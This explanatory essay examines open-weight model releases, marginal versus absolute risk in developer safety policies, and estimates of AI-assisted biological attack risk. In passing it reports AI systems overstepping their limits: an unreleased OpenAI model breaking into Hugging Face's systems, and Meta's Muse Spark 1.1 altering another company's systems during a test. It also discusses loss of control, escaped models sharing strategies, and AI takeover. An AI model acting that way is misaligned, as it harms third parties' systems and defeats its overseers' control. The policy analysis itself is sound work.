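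Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk could accumulate over a series of open releases, so developers should consider absolute risk too. They did not say at what level of risk a developer should stop.

### What withholding an equal model achieves

The reply is that a company protects almost nobody by withholding a model when people can download an equally capable one for free. An attacker will use the other model, while researchers and small companies lose a choice. This argument is strong, and it also weakens the case for treating open weights differently. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. NTIA's 2024 plan assumed that this gap might give a government about a year.

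The irreversibility of publishing a model matters much less when someone else will soon publish an equal one. If that happens after four months in the invented example, a publisher's decision affects only those four months, with 8 units of benefit and, if the model is dangerous, 40 units of harm. Publishing is still worthwhile only below a 20% chance of danger, but the limit for hosting falls from 75% to 25% because a hosted model that turns out to be safe has only four months to do some good.

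The limit for publishing stays at 20%, though. A rival four months away makes the decision less important, but it does not make a bad release good. If an equal model is already public, the release adds almost no harm, but much of its benefit is already available too. A developer that uses existing models to argue that its release adds little danger should apply the same baseline to the benefits it advertises. The benefits could still outweigh the harms, for instance if businesses trust one supplier more than another, but that needs a separate argument.

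The example also assumes that the rival will publish whatever other developers do. If rivals publish partly because others have, each release speeds up the next, and several developers reasoning this way could together cause the releases that each assumes will happen anyway.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in a framework they published in November 2026 for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They call for worst-case testing, as well as comparisons with existing tools and closed models to find out how much of the danger is new.

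Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models. A hosted model's filters and access checks reduce the risk, and once weights are public, a far wider range of people can modify the model. They don't specify how much lower the threshold should be. Instead, they recommend an overall judgement that also considers how well society could withstand the harm, so whether a model is acceptable could change from year to year.

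The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish a green model if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining. A yellow model calls for a restricted or gradual release, such as access for vetted researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a published model later turns out to be red, the developer has no way to respond, so any response must come from society.

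The amount of scrutiny a release gets depends on how it compares with the best closed models, which keep improving. A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. A model of fixed ability would therefore drift from the first group to the last without becoming any less useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the right threshold for release, but they don't say in which direction it should shift. A developer could lower the threshold because the total danger has grown, or raise it because everyone already has the ability.

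Tse and colleagues also leave out of the framework the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse. They promise to add it if evidence appears. That is a normal way to set priorities, but the evidence may appear only after a model has been released, when nobody can recall it.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more promising safeguards for open models, since a later user can't simply reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. Casper reports that models trained this way resisted harmful retraining about ten times better than models with safeguards added afterwards. The results evidently depend on the details of the filtering, because OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. Filtering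 also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, present this as an example of staged release.

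The public evidence was mostly benchmark scores, which the company published in the model card, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitGym tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3, an open model, tied with GLM-5.3 on a general index of ability. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
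|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, score in % | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a two-hour limit | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 added little beyond the closed models at finding flaws and was well behind them at exploiting flaws. But it solved almost three times as many exploitation tasks as Kimi K3, an open model. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss, that it was little better than existing open models, would therefore not have worked for GLM-5.3.

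The closed models' scores alone are also a misleading baseline, because the models' owners restrict what people can do with them. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on risky cyber and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete its cyber benchmark. An open model with lower scores may be more useful to an attacker who can't get around those refusals.

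GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another team with enough skill, data and computing power could in principle have made similar gains. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 should therefore have come close to GLM-5.3's scores, but whether it would have depends on how hard the testers tried. A year earlier, OpenAI's extra cyber training had barely improved gpt-oss. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had "developed faster than we expected", even though, according to Axios, it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws.

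The model card includes no biology tests, no results for a maliciously retrained version and no findings from the two weeks of safety evaluation. Z.ai may have done more than it published, but outsiders can't tell from the card whether the release met the standard the company helped write three months later. The licence adds little protection, because it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Hardware is a more practical obstacle. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a requirement of at least 217 GB, which rules out an ordinary home computer but not a rented server.

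Z.ai did publish evidence of benefits. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, working with two Chinese universities and several security firms, found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Hugging Face had also used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models, after American models declined to help. Both uses help defenders, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone has fixed it and the users have installed the fix, and two weeks is a short time for that.

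At the end of October, two months after the release, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that, in a test, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The finding does not prove that criminals had done this, or that other models couldn't. But Z.ai could no longer control how people modified or used the weights, as it had acknowledged in August.

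As far as is publicly known, no American authority had reviewed those weights either. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new AI models apparently excludes open-weight ones. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which could therefore be released without the review a closed model would get.

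Opponents say that requiring safeguards is pointless when users can strip them out, and that a ban on a published model would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too, and that a ban could still reach the websites and cloud companies that most users depend on. The objection about safeguards seems right, but it isn't an argument against testing. If safeguards won't last, the main protection left is the decision whether to publish, and making that decision well depends on testing the model first.

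## Safety policies that count rival models in the baseline

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it pointed to the open models that people could already download. Four months earlier, it had added a broader version of that reasoning, which also covers hosted models, to its safety policy. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies for advanced AI, and at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London.

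### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers High models, which significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical models, which open new routes. Since April 2025, a marginal-risk clause has allowed OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within days.

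The condition about staying more protective than the rival sets no minimum margin. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 51% and still meet this condition, although almost ten times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

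Rival models can affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't use the clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards for each High or Critical model are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The clause's conditions don't apply here, so the committee could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without any special announcement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal when this happens.

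In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal requirements in California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause about rivals.

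Google DeepMind has narrowed the part of its safety policy that takes other developers into account. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept an option to reduce security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Security here means protecting the model's weights from theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model equivalent to one already available.

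Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison with other models in its risk threshold. A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either one, so on a literal reading neither would be critical. If the same models came out a month apart, the first might be critical and the second not. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so Meta may interpret it less literally.

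### Anthropic before and after version 3

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would add only a little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

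This exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it an "escape clause" and point out that it made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. But many people thought Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously made strong promises that it could weaken if rivals did less. It now makes weaker promises and will add to them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. It dropped the implied promise to pause, but committed to keeping its existing protections, including the classifiers it introduced with Claude Opus 4, whatever its rivals do. Some stronger measures planned for future models, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, became recommendations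 for the whole industry.

Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, from July 2026. It commits to delaying models in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate progress in AI. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race where even one competitor with such a model can't make that argument, and Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to plan for.

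Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it made explicit in version 3.1 of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The table shows what a rival's model can change under each policy.

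| Developer and date of text | What a rival's model can change | Main limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for a High or Critical model | OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Protection of the weights against theft | The model's abilities must be close to those of public models with weaker security |
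| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | None in the test itself |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Stronger future safeguards, and delays for the most capable models | Existing protections stay in place |

### What the EU Code permits

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It treats protecting model weights separately from other safety measures. Williams and colleagues think Commitment 6, on security, appears to let a company assess its risk relative to open models. This approach is sensible and similar to Google DeepMind's reasoning about theft.

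They found it less clear whether a company may use the same argument under Commitment 5, which covers safety measures such as refusals and filters. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the uncertainty is unlikely to come from a careless reading. It is therefore unclear whether the Code would allow a company to weaken its biological filters because a rival had none.

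### Fixed and moving baselines in the policies

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. The paper calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it is fixed, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it moves to include the most dangerous models already available.

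Anthropic's policy sets a fixed risk threshold but lets its response depend partly on rivals. CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, concerns a model that could replace rare experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of the baseline for "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a model that can replace those experts crosses CB-2 even if current rival models can do the same. Once a model has crossed it, Anthropic promises at least its existing level of protection for a wider range of uses. The stronger measures it thinks the whole industry needs are only recommendations, and its commitments to adopt them depend partly on what rivals do.

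Other parts of the policy leave the baseline undefined. Anthropic recommends that developers show that their models will not make attackers "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A model that matches a dangerous rival model fails this test if the baseline is the risk in 2023, but it may pass if the baseline is the risk from attackers using the rival model.

The baseline can also determine which dangers a policy covers. The Frontier Model Forum considers these policies especially valuable where a model creates more risk than a similarly effective existing tool, and OpenAI tracks only risks that are "net new". If existing tools include last year's models, a policy could stop covering a danger because AI had already made it common.

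### How small increases add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule lets each release raise risk by up to 10% over the previous one, and that every developer uses the full allowance. After 20 releases, the risk is 1.1 to the power 20, or about 6.7 times the original, even though every release passed. The increases also grow, from 0.10 times the original risk for the first release to 0.61 times for the twentieth.

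A fixed limit of twice the original risk would allow seven releases. The seventh would bring the risk to 1.95 times the original, and the eighth to 2.14 times.

Uplift studies are also poor at detecting steps this small. If 10% of people succeed at a stand-in task with one model and 11% with the next, a trial would need nearly 15,000 people in each group for 80% power. A trial of realistic size would probably find no significant difference at any of the 20 steps. But if the success rate grew as fast as the risk, it would rise from 10% to 67% over the series, and a trial comparing the last model with the original tools would need only about 15 people in each group. A fixed baseline therefore makes the accumulated increase much easier to demonstrate, as well as to limit.

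But a fixed limit puts the burden on the eighth developer, which has to stop even though it adds no greater percentage of risk than each of the seven before it. If it stops while another developer releases an equal model, the risk passes the limit anyway. A company can use a fixed baseline to decide what to do with its own models, but a limit on total risk works only if someone can apply it to every developer. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baselines, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

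### What the limit should do when defences improve

The limit in this example applies to risk, so the level of dangerous ability it allows should change when defences change. Suppose better vaccines and stricter checks on DNA orders halve the expected harm at any given level of ability. Developers could then release models that would have quadrupled the risk under the old defences, because the new defences reduce it to twice the original. If each release raises risk by 10% over the previous one, the fifteenth release would be the first to cross the limit, instead of the eighth.

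The adjustment should also work in the other direction. If a government closed a screening programme and the expected harm doubled, the risk would reach the limit before anyone released another model. Developers should count only defences that already work, since a forecast that hospitals or software companies will adapt in time may be wrong.

When a baseline includes rival models, a rival's release of a dangerous model makes the next release look less risky but leaves the public no safer. A rule that allows 10% more risk than the last model also doesn't adjust for measures that do make people safer, such as better vaccines, because the percentage stays the same with or without them.

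### When a second equal model adds nothing

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest for misuse, where an attacker could use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues argued that a second, equivalent model would add no risk only if attackers knew about the first, could easily switch to it, and gained no further advantage from using both. They considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

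Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack each year. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with help from a model. A model without safeguards is already available, but only 30 of the 100 know about it and can run it. The expected number of successful attacks is 1.6 a year, with 0.9 from those 30 people and 0.7 from the other 70.

Now the developer of a much more popular model with the same ability removes its filters, and 80 of the 100 people use one model or the other. The expected number rises to 2.6, an increase of more than 60%. A test comparing the two models would show no difference in ability, and the 30 people who already had help gain nothing from the second model. The added harm comes from the 50 people who were not using the first model, so there would be none if all 100 had already been using it.

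Attackers might also succeed more often with both models than with either alone, for example if one is better at biology and the other at writing code. If using both raised the original 30 people's chance of success from 3% to 4%, that would add another 0.3 successful attacks a year. A developer that compares total scores could easily miss this effect.

The first two conditions are easiest to satisfy when the rival model is famous, free and simple to run. An open model often meets the first two but fails the third. Growth in deepfake models sped up after Flux came out, which is also a reason not to assume that an existing tool has already done all the harm it can.

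A company also has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. It may have only the rival's published scores, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or come from different tests. A short test may show that the rival's filters block few requests, but the rival may also use monitoring that outsiders can't see. Overestimating the model's abilities or underestimating its protection makes it easier to justify weaker safeguards. Companies sometimes test each other's models, which helps, and anyone can test an open model directly.

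A company's knowledge of even its own models can be poor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the account of OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that before the breach OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that can misjudge a model it built and can test freely should be cautious about claiming to have "rigorously confirmed" how dangerous another company's hosted model is.

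### Accidents and loss of control

Substitution matters much less when nobody is trying to cause harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical problem doesn't search for the model most likely to give dangerous advice. If a second company weakens its safeguards, its own users face a greater risk, whatever the first company's users already face. Other examples from Williams and colleagues are chatbots that reinforce delusions and chatbots that help with suicide. These harms grow with the number of people exposed, so two companies with equally unsafe models and a million vulnerable users each would cause about twice as much harm as one.

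The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers can't stop, also adds up across models. If each model independently has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two models have a combined chance of about 2%, and ten have a chance of about 9.6%. The chances may not be independent, though, because companies train models in similar ways. Two models could share a flaw and fail in the same circumstances, which would make the combined chance smaller. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that several escaped models could exchange code or strategies and become harder to control, which would increase the risk.

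The Hugging Face breach was much less serious than a catastrophe, but it came from one particular model on one company's systems, and it would have added to the total harm even if another developer's safeguards were weak. A clause that allows weaker protection because a rival has done the same therefore makes little sense for this kind of risk, even if all three conditions for misuse hold. OpenAI's clause covers whole capability areas, including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and does not distinguish misuse by people from harm by the model itself, so OpenAI would have to make that distinction when it assessed the overall risk.

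### Comparisons with transport and tort law

Under the European transport rule GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", the standard for a new railway rises as existing railways get safer, whereas a competitor clause can let the standard fall when one developer behaves badly. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

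Biological research is a closer parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the risk from one more relatively low, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new danger. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, and each can still leak the virus.

Tort law, which decides who must pay for a harm, has faced cases in which several parties each say they made no difference. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without that mine. The usual test, whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, would let all five escape liability. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore abandon it in such cases and hold every owner liable.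 Meta's definition of "uniquely enabling" closely resembles this but-for test.

This comparison works best when several models contribute to one person's injury, as they may with fake intimate images. It is weaker when an attacker uses only one of two equally capable models, because the unused model contributed nothing to the injury, while every mine in the example exposed the worker to asbestos. A company that removes a safeguard may still be in a worse legal position than one that never had it, since it can't easily claim it did not foresee the risk.

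### Anthropic's argument and Krueger's objection

Anthropic defends version 3 as a response to a collective-action problem, in which restraint works only if enough developers take part. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

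Williams and Freund think the problem is real and largely accept Anthropic's reasons. They reacted negatively to the new version at first, but viewed it more favorably as they studied it. Under the old version, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. If it left that promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have a reason to describe the added risk as small even when it wasn't. They would rather the company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break under pressure.

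The strength of the argument for continuing when rivals do depends on the type of risk. If attackers can switch to an equally useful rival model, one company's pause does not directly reduce misuse. For loss of control, suppose that five developers each run a model with an independent 1% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. If one developer stops, it falls to 3.9%, so a single company can remove about a fifth of the risk. If that company continued instead, its safety research would have to cut the risk from each of the five models to about 0.8% to achieve the same reduction. The research might achieve that or more, but nobody has measured its effect, and the company making the argument also earns money by continuing.

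Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. The collective-action argument and the fear of a race to the bottom both start from the observation that careless developers influence everyone else. They differ on whether a careful developer better counters that influence by staying in the race or by refusing to follow.

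David Krueger, who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with Casper and Hadfield-Menell, objects to marginal risk more fundamentally, arguing that it excuses unacceptable danger. The accumulation example supports him, because each of the 20 developers can correctly report that it added only 10%, and none has to defend a total of 6.7 times the original risk. A developer's earlier models are also part of every rival's baseline, so it can help create the situation it later cites as a reason to continue.

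However, absolute risk alone doesn't settle what one company should do. Even if the total danger is unacceptable, withdrawing a particular model might leave it unchanged, or increase it if the replacement is worse, so the company still needs to estimate the marginal effect of its decision. Krueger's objection has more force against treating a small difference as proof that a release is acceptable. A company can reasonably conclude that stopping alone would achieve little, but it must still admit that the industry, including itself, is running a risk that nobody should run. In that case the collective-action argument becomes a reason for regulation that applies to every developer. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing for this as hard as its own reasoning required. Its chief executive's November essay went further, calling for mandatory testing and power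 to block models.

### Reporting both kinds of risk

Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must discuss both absolute and marginal risk. It publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. For each threat model, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the danger from other developers' models.

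If Anthropic decides that the absolute risk from the industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to continue, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. A hypothetical report might state that AI has made a biological attack four times as likely as in 2023, and that withdrawing Anthropic's models would reduce this only to 3.9 times. A government would learn from these figures that it had a serious problem and that action against Anthropic alone would not solve it.

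If the marginal argument plays a major role in the report, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. This is stricter than OpenAI's clause, which requires a public announcement but no special approval from the board. The requirement still depends on Anthropic admitting that the marginal argument played a major role.

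Anthropic defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That wording implies that nobody can reduce those risks. This is reasonable for models with published weights, but a company that hosts a rival model can improve its filters, and a government can require the company to do so. A report that treated today's hosted models as a permanent part of the baseline would understate how much coordinated action could reduce risk.

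Outside checks are limited. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and Anthropic must disclose where it has removed material from the public version. But the policy automatically requires an external review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and omits information important for judging the risk from its public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Otherwise, Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high, how much its own models add and whether the benefits are worth it. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real gain in transparency, and when they wrote, no other leading developer was explaining its decisions in such a structured way. But they doubt that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would provoke the public reaction that a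 pause would.

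## Estimates of who would use AI for a biological attack

To report the absolute risk from its models, as Anthropic now promises to do, a company has to estimate how many people would use them in an attack. Testing the models can't show this. The estimate matters because the same uplift adds 500 times as many successful attacks if 50 novices try each year as if one tries every ten years.

The attackers' skill and money also matter, as does whatever stops them now. Good laboratory advice is of little use to a group that the police arrest when it tries to buy equipment, or to one that prefers to use guns.

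### How developers describe the attacker

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. One of the most specific came from Magic, which builds coding models. For cyberattacks, it imagined someone with three months, $1 million worth of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Other policies mention "well-resourced" or "moderate skill" attackers without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no descriptions either, although they can't monitor their models after release.

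Zhang wants developers to profile the attacker before they test a model, specifying technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This profile affects how the test should be designed. An attacker with plenty of time and money can let a model try a problem 100 times, so a test that allows five tries would underestimate the danger, though five may be realistic for an amateur in a hurry. Even a complete profile doesn't include an estimate of how many people fit it, or how many of them want to carry out an attack.

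### What past attackers managed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Islamic State, which at its height had about 30,000 fighters and taxed more people than live in New York City, never got beyond crude chemical weapons. Its predecessor in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but only the explosions killed people. These groups had willing members and money but failed to make an effective weapon or to spread it.

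If Aum failed because it lacked expertise, a model that supplies expertise could matter a great deal. But Aum had scientists, so it may not have lacked advice. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins already had the training and access to high-security laboratories, so a chatbot would probably have added little.

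History is a weak guide to the chance of success because there are so few cases, and the people involved had no AI to help them. If historians agreed that there had been ten serious attempts at a mass-casualty biological attack and that all ten failed, that record would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

Past attacks are more informative about what attackers prefer. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, accessible and reliable, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. People who want to kill have easier methods than biology, which keeps biological attempts rare. That protection would weaken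 if models made biological attacks much easier.

Terrorists adopt AI when it is useful to them. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and reported in July 2026 that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved biological weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

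### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over possible futures. In most years the models would cause few deaths or none, but in a rare year they would contribute to a pandemic that killed millions.

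For his two main inputs, Greenblatt put the death toll of a pandemic like COVID-19 at 30 million and guessed that the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give only 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected harm, so he may have been counting worse pandemics. He called the 100,000 figure quite uncertain.

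He compares against a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and companies protect their hosted models well, so his figure of 100,000 deaths covers all such releases together. The first release might account for most of the increase and the tenth for very little. The figure would be lower if hosted models had poor safeguards, because amateurs could then get some of the same help from them.

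Greenblatt wrote that the answer depends a lot on the number of "at-least-slightly-competent bioterrorists", but he didn't say how many he thought there were. To use invented numbers, if ten groups tried each year and the models gave each an extra 1 in 3,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 30 million people, the expected extra deaths would be 100,000 a year. The table keeps the 1 in 3,000 chance and varies the number of groups and the deaths per pandemic.

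| Groups that try each year | Expected deaths a year if a pandemic kills 1 million | Expected deaths a year if a pandemic kills 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 330 | 10,000 |
| 10 | about 3,300 | 100,000 |
| 100 | about 33,000 | 1 million |

The highest figure is 3,000 times the lowest, even though the model and the help it gives are the same for every figure. The number of groups could also change suddenly. Greenblatt worried that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

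Greenblatt's estimate also depends on defences. He thought that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of it, at least until models can help with advanced weapons research. His estimate applies only to models that help significantly, so Active Site's later finding that mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory doesn't refute it.

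A reader of the essay noted that epidemics since 1900 have killed, in an average year, a share of the world's population that would be about 2.4 million people today. Another 100,000 deaths a year would therefore be an increase of about 4%.

### Why Greenblatt did not oppose release

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that much larger than those of offering the same models as a hosted service. He thought release would do more harm than good on those grounds alone.

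But he also put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at roughly 30%. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain models and examine how they work, and releasing them makes the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these effects probably reduced the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths. He still called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and would not campaign for it. He advised people whose main worry is takeover not to campaign against it either.

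The reduction doesn't have to be large. A hundred thousand people are about 0.0012% of the world's population, so a year of open release would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the expected share of humanity that dies in a takeover by roughly a thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small or be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. The benefit would also shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to their hosted models. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

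Someone could accept Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths and reject his conclusion, or accept his conclusion even if the estimate were ten times higher. Policymakers could not settle this disagreement by testing a model's biological abilities.

### What forecasters expect

Surveys are an alternative to relying on a single person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

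| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
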